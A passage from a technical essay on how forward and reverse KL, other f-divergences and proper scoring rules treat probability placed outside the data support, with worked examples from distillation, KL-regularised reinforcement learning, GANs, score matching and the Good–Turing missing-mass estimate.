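The narrow fit has a forward KL of 35.3 because half of the data lie around −3, twelve standard deviations from its centre. Almost all its samples are plausible, but it misses half of the distribution. Which half it misses depends on where the optimisation starts. Even if one peak held 90 per cent of the data and the other 10 per cent, a Gaussian on the smaller peak would still be a local minimum, with a reverse KL of 2.30 nats compared with 0.11 for one on the larger peak.

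### Why the reverse KL cannot simply replace maximum likelihood

Given these figures, a developer who wants only plausible samples might prefer to minimise the reverse KL from the start. Expanding it shows the obstacle:

KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) log q(x) − Σ q(x) log p(x)

The developer can estimate the first sum by sampling from the model and using the probabilities it assigns to those samples. The second sum requires log p(x) at the same samples, and the training examples do not provide it.

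If the sample's empirical distribution p̂ replaces p, the reverse KL is infinite for any model that gives probability to an outcome missing from the sample, because p̂(x) = 0 there. In the ten-day weather record without snow, this rules out every model that allows snow, including the true distribution. For a corpus of text, it rules out every model that can produce a new sentence. The reverse KL is smallest at q = p̂, a model that only repeats its training examples.

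One can first fit a density to the sample and use that. *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (2022) does something similar to train a controller on recorded behaviour, building a probability function from samples to compare the controller's actions with the recorded ones. The result depends on the estimate. If a density fitted by maximum likelihood fills the gap between two peaks, the reverse KL towards that density permits outputs in the gap.

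The reverse KL is useful when p is a formula or another model. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior distribution of an unknown quantity z after observing data x is p(x, z) / p(x). A statistician can usually compute the numerator at any z, but the denominator requires a sum or integral over every possible z. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution q(z) by minimising its reverse KL to the posterior. The unknown denominator only adds log p(x) to the objective, and this term is the same for every q, so it does not affect the best fit. Minimising the forward KL would require samples from the posterior, which are often as hard to obtain as the denominator.

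### Distillation from a teacher

In distillation, a small student model learns from a larger teacher. The teacher gives a probability for any text the student writes, so the developer can estimate the reverse KL. The target p is now the teacher's distribution, including any probability the teacher misplaces.

In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued for the reverse KL because a small student cannot represent everything a large teacher can write. Under the forward KL, such a student spreads probability into regions where the teacher has almost none. Their method samples responses mainly from the student and scores each token by summing log p − log q over that token and all later ones. It then uses a policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method, to make high-scoring tokens more likely.

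The basic method was unstable, and they made three changes to it. They calculated the immediate score of the next token exactly by summing over the vocabulary, mixed 20 per cent of the teacher's distribution into the sampling, and normalised scores by length, because the raw objective favoured short or even empty responses. They trained on about 12,500 instructions with human-written responses. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student with a 13-billion-parameter teacher. The GPT-4 score is the total of GPT-4's ratings for the model's responses, as a percentage of the total for the reference answers. Rouge-L measures overlap in wording with the reference answers.

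| Training of the student | GPT-4 score, Dolly test set | Rouge-L, Dolly | Rouge-L, Unnatural Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responses only | 73.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| Forward KL to the teacher, token by token | 73.7 | 27.4 | 37.9 |
| Texts written by the teacher | 73.6 | 27.5 | 37.6 |
| MiniLLM | 76.4 | 29.0 | 40.2 |
| The teacher itself | 79.0 | 29.7 | 38.5 |

On Dolly, the student's loss on real responses was 3.95 after MiniLLM, slightly worse than the 3.89 after ordinary fine-tuning. Coverage therefore fell slightly, but MiniLLM's training also included a maximum likelihood term on a pre-training corpus, so the experiment does not show how much coverage would fall with reverse KL alone.

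Without length normalisation, the Rouge-L score of a small GPT-2 student on Dolly fell from 24.6 to 14.7. When length normalisation was kept but the teacher was no longer used in sampling, the score fell to 20.4. In both cases the reverse KL decreased during training, but the student learned to write repeated, short or meaningless strings that the teacher gave high probability.

The omission formula explains how this can happen. Suppose the student's reverse KL is 0.1 nats per token over responses of 100 tokens, or 10 nats per response. Suppose also that the teacher produces a certain kind of degenerate string once in a thousand responses. A student that produced only these strings, with the same relative probabilities as the teacher, would have a reverse KL of −log 0.001, or 6.9 nats. This is lower than the first student's 10 nats, so the degenerate student would do better on the measure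 that training minimises.

*On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) calls the reverse KL "unhackable" on the grounds that a low value always means the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. This is true when the reverse KL is close to zero, because the student must then closely match the teacher. It can fail at several nats per response, as Gu and colleagues' degenerate students show.

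Thinking Machines Lab used a simpler method. The student writes a solution, the teacher calculates the probability of each token in it, and the student's reward for each token is log p − log q, regardless of later tokens. The student was Qwen3-8B-Base, already fine-tuned on 400,000 prompts with solutions from another model, and it scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts raised this to 70 per cent. By extrapolation, further fine-tuning would need about two million prompts to reach the same score, and 9 to 30 times as much computation as distillation, depending on whether the computation used to produce the solutions is included.

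The experiment followed an earlier result from the developers of Qwen3, which Thinking Machines Lab also reports. Starting from 55.0 per cent on the same contest, reinforcement learning reached 67.6 per cent in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4 per cent in 1,800. Fu, Huang and colleagues describe on-policy distillation as increasingly common in training reasoning models, and give MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 as further examples.

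The initial fine-tuning is essential. Thinking Machines Lab notes that fine-tuning, which minimises the forward KL, adds support for new tokens, and reverse-KL methods then work within the support the student already has. This agrees with the gradient above, which is close to zero for anything the student hardly ever writes.

Neither study isolates the effect of the divergence's direction, because both also changed the source of the training text. A student model trained on prefixes it generated might improve under either divergence. Generalised knowledge distillation, which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023, separates the two choices, so a developer can combine student-generated text with various divergences.

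*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) varied the direction of the KL and the source of the prefixes separately. Reverse KL gave higher average accuracy whether or not the student wrote the prefixes. It also made the student's predictions more concentrated, which affected later reinforcement learning. With a Qwen3-4B teacher and student-written prefixes, the reverse-KL student's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from about 45 per cent to about 36 during reinforcement learning, while the forward-KL student's rose from about 40 per cent to about 45.

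Which divergence performs better can also depend on the measure of success. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports distilling a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher into a 546-million-parameter student, with a cross-entropy of 2.42 nats under the forward KL and 2.70 under the reverse, and recommends the forward KL. One would expect the forward KL to do better on this measure, because cross-entropy on data rewards coverage. Gu and colleagues instead evaluated the student's own responses, which doesn't penalize the student for leaving out other possible responses as long as the ones it writes are good.

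### Reinforcement learning as reverse KL

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs and makes those with a high reward more probable. For language models, developers often subtract a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference, usually the model before this stage. With reward R(y), reference p_ref and penalty strength β, the objective to maximise is

J(q) = Σ q(y) R(y) − β KL(q||p_ref)

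Define a target distribution by tilting the reference towards high reward:

h(y) = p_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives log h(y) = log p_ref(y) + R(y)/β − log Z. Put this into the reverse KL from q to h:

KL(q||h) = KL(q||p_ref) − (1/β) Σ q(y) R(y) + log Z = −J(q)/β + log Z

Since log Z does not depend on q, maximising J is the same as minimising KL(q||h), and the best possible model is h. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) credits Tomasz Korbak and colleagues with the corresponding result for gradients. Maximising J does not require calculating Z, just as variational inference does not require calculating the denominator of the posterior.

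Suppose the reference gives a wrong answer probability 0.9 and the right one 0.1, with rewards of 0 and 1 respectively. At β = 0.5 the tilt multiplies the weight of the right answer by e², raising its probability in the target to 0.45. At β = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰ and the probability is 0.9996.

If an output has zero probability under the reference, the penalty ensures that it also has zero probability under h, whatever its reward. But a language model with a softmax output gives every text some probability, and when β is small, a high reward can increase a tiny probability enormously. Optimizing for reward can therefore exploit the errors of a base model trained to imitate.

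A forward-KL penalty, β KL(p_ref||q), offers less protection. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that its optimum can place probability where the reference has none, if the reward there is higher. Suppose every output inside the reference's support has reward 0 and some output outside it has reward 1. Moving probability ε outside the support raises the expected reward by ε and, by the formula for off-support mass, the penalty by −β log(1 − ε), so the best choice is ε = 1 − β. At β = 0.1, nine tenths of the model's outputs would lie outside the reference's support.

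### The dispute over "mode-seeking"

Textbooks call the reverse KL mode-seeking and the forward KL mass-covering because of fits like the single Gaussian above. That example depends on a model family too small to contain p. If the model instead has both peaks and we fit only the weight w of the left one, both divergences have their single minimum at w = ½. Minimizing the reverse KL therefore keeps both peaks when the model can represent them.

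Wu and colleagues make this objection for distillation. At a given prefix, a student's softmax can take any shape over the vocabulary, and the derivatives of both the forward and reverse KL with respect to the logits are all zero only when the student's distribution q equals the teacher's distribution p. In small simulations, both divergences brought the student to the teacher's distribution within 200 passes over the data. They differed early in training, when the forward KL fitted the teacher's most probable tokens first and the reverse KL fitted the improbable ones first.

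They also distilled GPT-2 and LLaMA teachers into smaller students and scored each student on three test sets. They call the difference between the divergences minor, but the reverse KL had the higher Rouge-L score in five of the six comparisons, by up to 1.71 points. The forward KL scored 0.84 points higher in the sixth. A combination that weighted the two divergences according to where the student's errors lay scored higher than either one in all six.

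*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) replies that the shared optimum assumes a student large enough to match the teacher and training that reaches the exact minimum, neither of which is usual. This seems right, because a student computes its predictions at all prefixes from one limited set of weights, so being able to match the teacher at one prefix does not mean it can match the teacher at all of them. Even without that limit, a student that gives an output almost no probability gets a very weak signal to raise it again. The labels describe tendencies when capacity and training are limited, as they are when developers use these objectives.

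Some methods combine the two directions. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* adds the forward KL to the reverse KL where the teacher's prediction is uncertain. Across six mathematics benchmarks, this raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by 1.37 to 5.05 percentage points, with the largest gain for the largest student.

For reinforcement learning, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the labels distract from the main question, whether h, the optimum, has several peaks. Under common settings it does not. If two outputs are equally probable under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one is e¹⁰⁰ times as probable under h, a factor of more than 10⁴³. If their rewards are equal, h keeps them in the reference's proportions at any β, so a good answer that was rare relative to another good answer stays just as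 rare relative to it.

They tested the second case by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. This is more collapse than their theory predicts, since the optimum keeps both answers in their original proportions. The shape of the target therefore can't fully explain the collapse, and training must have contributed to it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes collapse among outcomes of comparable quality to the maximisation of expected reward itself.

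GX-Chen and colleagues remedy this by changing the reward. They give every output above a quality threshold a bonus that exactly cancels its disadvantage under the reference, so all these outputs are equally probable in the new target. Many runs then produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. But the bonus also removes the reference's protection against strange outputs. Any text that passes the threshold becomes as probable as the best ordinary answer, however improbable it was under the reference, so the method needs a reward that keeps bad strange texts below the threshold.

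Papers disagree about whether a forward-KL penalty preserves variety. In experiments reported in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), models trained with a reverse-KL penalty settled on one style of solution and solved fewer problems when allowed several attempts, while those trained with a forward-KL penalty kept several styles and improved. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the forward-KL penalty also allows collapse when differences in reward are large. If the best strategy has probability 0.2 under the reference and earns a reward 0.1 higher than every other, then at β = 0.001 all the others together keep at most 0.8 per cent of the probability.

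The two results are compatible. Under the reverse-KL penalty at the same settings, the other strategies would keep a share of about 10⁻⁴³. Both models have collapsed by any ordinary standard, but in a hundred attempts a strategy used 0.8 per cent of the time will probably appear at least once, while one with a share of 10⁻⁴³ almost certainly will not. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the reverse-KL penalty as a guarantee against collapse because the optimum gives every possible output a probability above zero, but a probability of 10⁻⁴³ also meets that condition.

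The labels are also a poor guide to what a model forgets. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than fine-tuning does, although it notes that one might expect the reverse because fine-tuning is the mass-covering method. The difference arises because fine-tuning covers the mass of its new dataset, which may contain no examples of the old abilities, whereas the target in KL-regularised reinforcement learning is a reweighted version of the model that already had them.

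## Do other divergences and scoring rules treat this probability differently?

Most alternatives to maximum likelihood penalise small amounts of off-support mass about as heavily as it does, or less. They differ from it mainly in how they penalise omissions, and a few also account for how far a misplaced outcome lies from the data.

### One formula for a family of divergences

Forward and reverse KL are both f-divergences. An f-divergence applies a function f to the ratio of the two probabilities at each outcome and averages the result over the model distribution:

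D_f(p||q) = Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x))

The function f must be convex, meaning its graph never bends downwards, and f(1) must be 0. The choice f(t) = t log t gives the forward KL, and f(t) = −log t gives the reverse KL.

At an outcome outside the support, the ratio is 0, so the outcome contributes q(x) f(0). Together, these outcomes contribute ε f(0), no matter how q divides that mass among them. So moving probability from a sensible sentence to random characters doesn't change any f-divergence if p gives both probability zero.

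The value of f(0) alone does not determine how much a divergence penalizes off-support mass. The contribution from inside the support also counts. Adding any multiple of t − 1 to f can change f(0) but leaves the divergence unchanged, because p and q both sum to 1. For example, f(t) = t log t and f(t) = t log t − t + 1 both give the forward KL, but f(0) is 0 for the first, which suggests no penalty, and 1 for the second.

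Inside S, the average of p(x)/q(x) under the restricted model q_S is 1/(1 − ε). Because f is convex, the average of f is at least f of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the least total cost of off-support mass ε is

C(ε) = ε f(0) + (1 − ε) f(1/(1 − ε))

A model reaches this minimum when it divides the probability inside S in the same proportions as p. The last column below gives the penalty for the opposite error, in which the model omits outcomes that make up 0.01 of the data and is otherwise accurate.

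| Divergence | Least cost of off-support mass ε | At ε = 0.01 | As ε approaches 1 | Omitting 0.01 of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log(1 − ε) | 0.0101 | infinite | infinite |
| Pearson chi-squared, Σ (p − q)²/q | ε/(1 − ε) | 0.0101 | infinite | infinite |
| Total variation, ½ Σ \|p − q\| | ε | 0.0100 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| Squared Hellinger, Σ (√p − √q)² | 2 − 2√(1 − ε) | 0.0100 | 2 | 0.0100 |
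| Jensen-Shannon | ½[log(2/(2 − ε)) + (1 − ε) log(2(1 − ε)/(2 − ε)) + ε log 2] | 0.0035 | 0.693 | 0.0035 |
| Reverse KL | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0.0101 |
| Neyman chi-squared, Σ (p − q)²/p | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0.0101 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of KL(p||m) and KL(q||m), where m is an equal mixture of p and q. Some authors swap the names Pearson and Neyman.

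Comparing these figures across divergences isn't quite fair, because multiplying a divergence by a constant changes every number in its row without changing which model is best. It is more informative to compare off-support mass with an ordinary error under the same divergence. In the town with a 0.6 probability of sun and 0.3 of rain, a model might move 0.01 from sun to rain or put 0.01 on sandstorms. The sandstorm error increases the forward KL 41 times as much as the rain error does, Jensen-Shannon 56 times as much, and total variation by the same amount. By this comparison, the forward KL is far stricter about off-support mass than total variation and slightly more lenient than Jensen-Shannon, whereas on the original figures it is at least as strict as both.

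The forward KL differs from both in becoming infinite when the model gives zero probability to a region that contains data. Suppose 99.9% of the data is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rest is spread evenly between 3 and 4, and the model must be uniform on a single interval. Maximum likelihood still chooses the interval from 0 to 4, which puts half the model's probability in the gap. Minimising total variation gives the interval from 0 to 1, with a distance of 0.001. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, show the same contrast with a single Gaussian fitted to two peaks, and call the forward KL's behaviour "data void overestimation".

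### Near misses and far misses

To penalise an absurd outcome more than a near miss, a loss needs some measure of distance between outcomes. The Wasserstein distance treats the two distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that is large when x and y are similar:

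MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from p, and y and y′ are independent draws from q.

Suppose a measurement is always 0 in the data, and a model assigns probability 0.99 to 0 and 0.01 to another value a. The Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.01|a|. With the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), the MMD is 0.01 √(2 − 2 exp(−a²/2)).

| Misplaced value a | Forward KL | Wasserstein | MMD |
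|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0101 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.0101 | 0.010 | 0.0089 |
| 5 | 0.0101 | 0.050 | 0.0141 |
| 50 | 0.0101 | 0.500 | 0.0141 |

The Wasserstein penalty keeps growing as the misplaced value moves farther from the data. With this kernel, the MMD also grows at first but levels off once the value is several kernel widths away, so it doesn't distinguish far values from much farther ones.

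A penalty that depends on distance doesn't guarantee a model that covers the data. When Theis and colleagues fitted a single isotropic Gaussian to a mixture, minimising either MMD or Jensen-Shannon divergence put the Gaussian on one peak, where it missed the rest of the mixture. The result did not depend on where the optimisation started.

A Wasserstein distance is also useful only if the underlying distance between images reflects how similar they look. Theis and colleagues cut a 28-by-28-pixel window from each CIFAR-10 training image, shifted the window by a few pixels, and looked for the nearest original by Euclidean distance between pixel values. A shift of only two pixels was enough to change the nearest neighbour, although the picture had hardly changed. A Wasserstein distance built on pixel differences could therefore place a slightly shifted photograph farther from the original than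 a different picture.

For text, one can compare features that a network computes from whole passages. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) fine-tunes language models to match the average features of their continuations to those of real continuations of the same prefix. The loss is the squared distance between the two averages, which is the squared MMD with the inner product of the features as its kernel. If the features are rich enough to determine the distribution, the loss is zero only at q = p. Otherwise, the model can misplace probability without increasing the loss, as long as the average features stay the same. Squaring also keeps the loss small for small errors. If a model that otherwise matches the data moves 0.01 of its probability to texts whose average features lie at distance d from those of the data, the loss is 0.0001 d². In practice, the method adds ordinary cross-entropy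 to this loss.

### Score matching and added noise

Score matching is much more lenient than maximum likelihood. It trains a network s(x) to predict the gradient of the log density, a vector that points towards the steepest increase in density. Statisticians call this gradient the score, which is a different thing from the scores that rate forecasts. The loss is

½ E_p ‖s(x) − ∇ log p(x)‖²

and an equivalent formula needs only samples from p. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, point out that the average runs over the data, so a region with almost no data contributes almost nothing. They trained a network on two clusters centred at (−5, −5) and (5, 5), holding one fifth and four fifths of the data, and its predictions were reliable only close to the two centres.

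Unlike maximum likelihood, score matching does not penalise probability placed off the support. If q(x) = (1 − ε) p(x) on S, then log q and log p differ there by the constant log(1 − ε), so their gradients are equal and the loss is at its minimum for every ε below 1.

Song and Ermon make the same argument about the proportions of separated clusters. The score inside each cluster doesn't depend on the cluster's share of the data. They generated samples by Langevin dynamics, which starts from a random point and repeatedly takes a small step along the score plus random noise. Even with the exact scores for their two clusters, the samples were split between the clusters in the wrong proportions.

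A random starting point usually lies far from the data, where the network has had almost no training. To fix this, Song and Ermon add Gaussian noise to the training examples. For the two peaks at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the density midway between them is about 10⁻⁸, so no sample of realistic size would contain a point there. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 raises that density to 0.08, which gives the network plenty of examples between the peaks.

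Heavy noise also blurs the distribution, so they train one network on a series of noise levels and give it the noise level as an input. The sampler begins with the scores for the heaviest noise, which are accurate over a wide region, and moves to lighter noise as it approaches the data. This restored the correct proportions in the two-cluster example. On raw CIFAR-10 photographs, the training loss fell and then fluctuated irregularly, but it converged once they added very slight noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

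Noise can also make the reverse KL usable. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* adds the same noise to the data and to the model's samples, so that both distributions cover the whole space. The reverse KL between the noisy distributions is finite for the examples above and is still zero only when q = p, but it now also depends on how far the misplaced probability is from the data. If the data are always 0, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the model puts 0.01 of its probability at 5, the noisy reverse KL is about 0.07 nats, and it rises to about 12.4 nats if that probability is at 50 instead. The forward KL between the noisy distributions never exceeds 0.0101 nats, however far away the misplaced probability is.

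### The Brier and spherical scores

The Brier and spherical scores tend to be worse than the log loss at detecting misplaced probability, even though they use the whole forecast and the log loss does not.

The Brier score adds up (q(y) − o(y))² over all outcomes, where o(y) is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Its expected value exceeds the minimum by Σ (q(y) − p(y))². For a model that is accurate apart from off-support mass ε, this excess is

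ε² Σ p(y)² + Σ q(y)²

where the first sum runs over the support and the second over outcomes outside it. Putting 0.01 on sandstorms costs 0.000146, which is less than the 0.0002 for moving 0.01 from sun to rain. Spreading the 0.01 over a thousand impossible kinds of weather lowers the cost to 0.000046. The Brier score therefore responds to how concentrated the misplaced probability is, but not to which impossible outcomes hold it.

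The spherical score is q(x)/‖q‖, where x is the outcome that occurred and ‖q‖ is the square root of Σ q(y)². Higher scores are better, and the average score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the probability vectors q and p. Thinly spread probability barely changes that angle. If the weather model spread half its probability evenly over 50,000 impossible outcomes, its average spherical score would fall by only 0.000015 from a maximum of 0.678, while its log loss would rise by 0.693 nats.

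Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, encountered this flatness when they wanted a model to spread a tenth of its probability evenly over 100 labels, a common way to avoid overconfidence. A model that did so had an expected spherical score of 0.9011, while one that put all its probability on a single label had 0.9010. Because the difference was so small, they had to add a logarithmic penalty for labels with too little probability.

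Both scores treat outcomes as labels with no distances between them. A proper score can also use distance. For example, a kernel score rates a forecast by the similarity between its samples and the outcome, and its expected excess is the squared MMD. It cannot detect differences between distributions that the kernel does not capture.

### Image models and the question of sharpness

Most of these divergences share the reverse KL's drawback of requiring the value of p(x). The blog post *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) sketches a proof that the forward KL is the only f-divergence whose gradient a developer can estimate from data samples alone. Writing t for p(x)/q(x), the gradient of any f-divergence is

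Σ p(x) [f(t)/t − f′(t)] ∇ log q(x)

A developer who doesn't know p(x) can't compute t, so the bracket has to be a constant. Solving for this condition gives t log t, up to a constant factor and terms that don't affect the gradient.

Adversarial training avoids this problem by using a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the ratio from samples. With an ideal discriminator, the original form minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and *f-GAN* (2016) extended the method to other f-divergences. Many researchers attributed the sharp images of generative adversarial networks (GANs) to this choice of divergence. They also blamed the forward KL for the blurry images of variational autoencoders, which maximise a lower bound on the likelihood.

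Ian Goodfellow once held this view but argues against it in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017). GANs trained to minimise the forward KL still produce sharp images and cover only a few modes of the data, so something other than the choice of divergence must cause both features. He adds that the reason for the sharpness is not entirely clear.

Two other papers suggest that GANs do not simply minimise one known divergence. *Improved generator objectives for GANs* (2016) argues that the generator loss used in practice targets something like the reverse KL, which would explain the missing modes. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) reports that GANs with this loss succeeded on a problem where the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives no useful gradient. This happens when the supports of p and q do not overlap, because the divergence is then 0.693 however far apart they are. Something other than the slope of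 the Jensen-Shannon divergence must therefore have guided the generator towards the data in that experiment.

Some evidence suggests that the divergence matters when no discriminator is involved. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* trained the same small network on handwritten digits with the forward and the reverse KL, and the reverse-KL samples were sharper. But the standard deviation of the added noise was 0.8 for the reverse KL and 0.2 for the forward, so the direction of the KL was not the only difference. This result does not conflict with Goodfellow's evidence, because the divergence may affect how sharp a weak model's samples are without accounting for the sharpness of GAN samples.

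### Language models trained on other losses

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, directly measured how much probability different objectives leave on impossible outcomes. They invented languages in which each word depends only on the previous one, so p was known, and made half of all word pairs impossible. They then trained a small network on 50,000 sequences from each language. They report the average probability the network gives an impossible next word. Multiplying this by the number of impossible words gives the approximate off-support mass of a prediction.

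| Objective | Off-support mass, 20 words | Jensen-Shannon from p, 20 words | Off-support mass, 1,000 words | Jensen-Shannon from p, 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.0014 | 0.0007 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Reverse KL | 0.0001 | 0.136 | 0.0006 | 0.685 |
| Weighted sum of both | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0005 | 0.214 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

With 1,000 words, a network that spread its probability evenly would have an off-support mass of 0.5, so maximum likelihood had hardly begun to separate possible from impossible words. The reverse KL removed nearly all the off-support mass, but the resulting model's divergence from p was close to the maximum of 0.693, so it no longer covered most of the language. With 50 words, the reverse KL left more probability on impossible words than maximum likelihood did.

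In the Jensen-Shannon rows, networks trained to minimise this divergence ended up further from p, as measured by the same divergence, than networks trained by maximum likelihood. The alternatives to maximum likelihood need gradients that pass through samples from the model, and the difficulty of optimising them could outweigh any theoretical advantage they have.

For real text p is unknown. Zhang and colleagues start from the sum

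−η Σ p(x) log q(x) − (1 − η) Σ q(x) log p(x)

where η lies between 0 and 1. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy and the second is the reverse cross-entropy. They replace log p(x) with p(x) in the second term, which lets them rewrite its gradient as an average over the data. After one more approximation, the method is ordinary training with a weight of η + (1 − η) q on each token, where q is the probability the model already gives that token.

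This version doesn't use what the model generates, so it adds no information about which outcomes are impossible. It does change which prediction minimizes the loss. If two tokens occur with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, then at η = 0.5 the loss is lowest when the model gives 0.77 to the first. This makes predictions sharper than the data and takes probability from rare tokens, whether they are good or bad. In the invented languages, it barely changed the total probability of impossible words, which fell from 0.0014 to 0.0013 with 20 words and stayed at 0.44 with 1,000.

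The sharpening did improve samples. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models and scored their samples with Mauve, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human texts and has a best value of 1. On Wikipedia text, the largest model scored 0.75 after maximum likelihood and 0.95 after MixCE. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token, rose from 18.2 to 23.4, so it predicted real text worse. Human judges preferred the MixCE samples by 135 to 85, with 95 ties. The judges also preferred MixCE on general web text, but not on stories. However, most of the benefit was available without retraining, because when both models sampled only from the most probable tokens, with the cut-off tuned for each, the Mauve scores were 0.96 and 0.97.

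Ji and colleagues' TaiLr method aims at total variation and arrives at a similar weighting. Total variation also depends on p, and they replace p at each position with a distribution that puts everything on the token that occurred. Averaged over the data, this gives an upper bound on the total variation, but the bound and the total variation do not have the same minimum. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, an exact model has a total variation of 0 and a bound of 0.42, while a model that always predicts the first token has a bound of 0.30. To reduce the variance of the estimate, they mix the model's own prediction into the replacement, and the weight on each token becomes

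q / (γ + (1 − γ) q)

where γ runs from 0, which is maximum likelihood, to 1.

Integrating this weighted gradient shows that TaiLr maximises the average of log(γ + (1 − γ) q), divided by 1 − γ. This quantity stays finite at q = 0, so the penalty for omitting a token is finite, as it is under total variation. With two possible tokens, the best prediction assigns zero probability to any token rarer than γ/(1 + γ), or about 9 per cent at γ = 0.1. Ji and colleagues soften this effect with a lower limit on the weight. They report less overestimation of corrupted text on synthetic data without a loss of diversity.

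Shao and colleagues compared the log loss with the Brier and spherical scores. A Brier score over whole texts would require a sum over every possible text, so they applied it to each next-token prediction. They tested the models on two translation tasks and one summarisation task, using BLEU and Rouge-L, which measure overlap with human reference texts. Models trained from scratch did best with the log loss and worst with the Brier score. The Brier and spherical scores helped only when used in a second stage of training, after the log loss.

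| Training | BLEU, English to German | BLEU, English to French | Rouge-L, news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss only | 27.61 | 41.92 | 36.41 |
| MixCE | 27.75 | 42.03 | 36.85 |
| TaiLr | 27.95 | 42.12 | 36.06 |
| Log loss, then Brier | 28.01 | 42.50 | 36.78 |
| Log loss, then spherical | 28.07 | 42.09 | 36.73 |

Most of these differences are under half a point, but fine-tuning LLaMA-7B to follow instructions produced larger ones. Its English-to-German BLEU was 25.42 with the log loss and 29.15 with the Brier score. These results are little evidence about off-support mass, because the models produced their answers by beam search, which looks for a highly probable text. Probability spread over bad but unlikely texts would seldom affect the scores.

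Total variation has a clearer advantage when p is available and overlap is the goal. In speculative decoding, a small draft module proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. With a suitable random rule for rejecting proposals, the main model accepts a share Σ min(p(y), q(y)) of them, which is one minus the total variation between the main model p and the draft q. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained draft modules for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with several losses in *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026). On mathematics, the acceptance rate was 75.0 per cent with cross-entropy, 76.3 with the reverse KL and 77.4 with total variation. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the rates were 90.3, 91.3 and 95.5, in the same order.

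The gain from total variation comes from how it treats rare tokens that the draft underestimates, not from a harsher penalty on impossible tokens. Li and colleagues show that, for a token with p(y) = 0, the derivative of the total variation with respect to the token's logit is q(y) times S′, where S′ is the total probability the draft gives to tokens that it does not overestimate. The forward KL's derivative for the same token is q(y), and S′ is at most 1, so total variation pushes an impossible token down no harder than maximum likelihood does. The forward KL pulls up underestimated tokens in proportion to the shortfall, p(y) − q(y), while the pull from total variation is at most q(y) and fades as q(y) approaches zero. A small draft module can then use its limited capacity for common tokens. That suits a module whose mistakes the main model will catch, but a model that had to produce the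 final text by itself would lose some of the variety in its data.

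## Why do trained models place probability outside the data support?

Maximum likelihood selects p itself, and the off-support mass ε is zero, if the data are unlimited, the model family contains p and the optimiser is perfect. Real training meets none of these conditions. Gradient descent leaves some probability on impossible outputs because the gradient that lowers their probability shrinks as that probability falls. Even a perfect optimiser would leave some, because a finite sample does not show which unseen outcomes are possible, the model family may contain nothing close to p, and some architectures cannot give an outcome zero probability.

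### Finite data and the missing mass

If a model gives zero probability to a valid outcome missing from its training sample, its loss becomes infinite the first time that outcome occurs. To predict new data well, a model must therefore keep some probability for outcomes it has never seen. The right amount is the missing mass, which is the total probability under p of outcomes absent from the sample.

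We can estimate the missing mass without knowing p. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of observations whose outcome appears exactly once. Suppose a birdwatcher records 20 birds: eight sparrows, five pigeons, three robins, a wren, a heron, a jay and a kingfisher. Four of the 20 observations are of species seen once, so the estimated probability that the next bird belongs to a species not yet recorded is 4/20, or 0.2.

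The estimate works because an outcome with probability p(x) is absent from N independent observations with probability (1 − p(x))ᴺ. The expected missing mass is therefore

Σ p(x) (1 − p(x))ᴺ

and the expected share of observations seen once is

Σ p(x) (1 − p(x))ᴺ⁻¹

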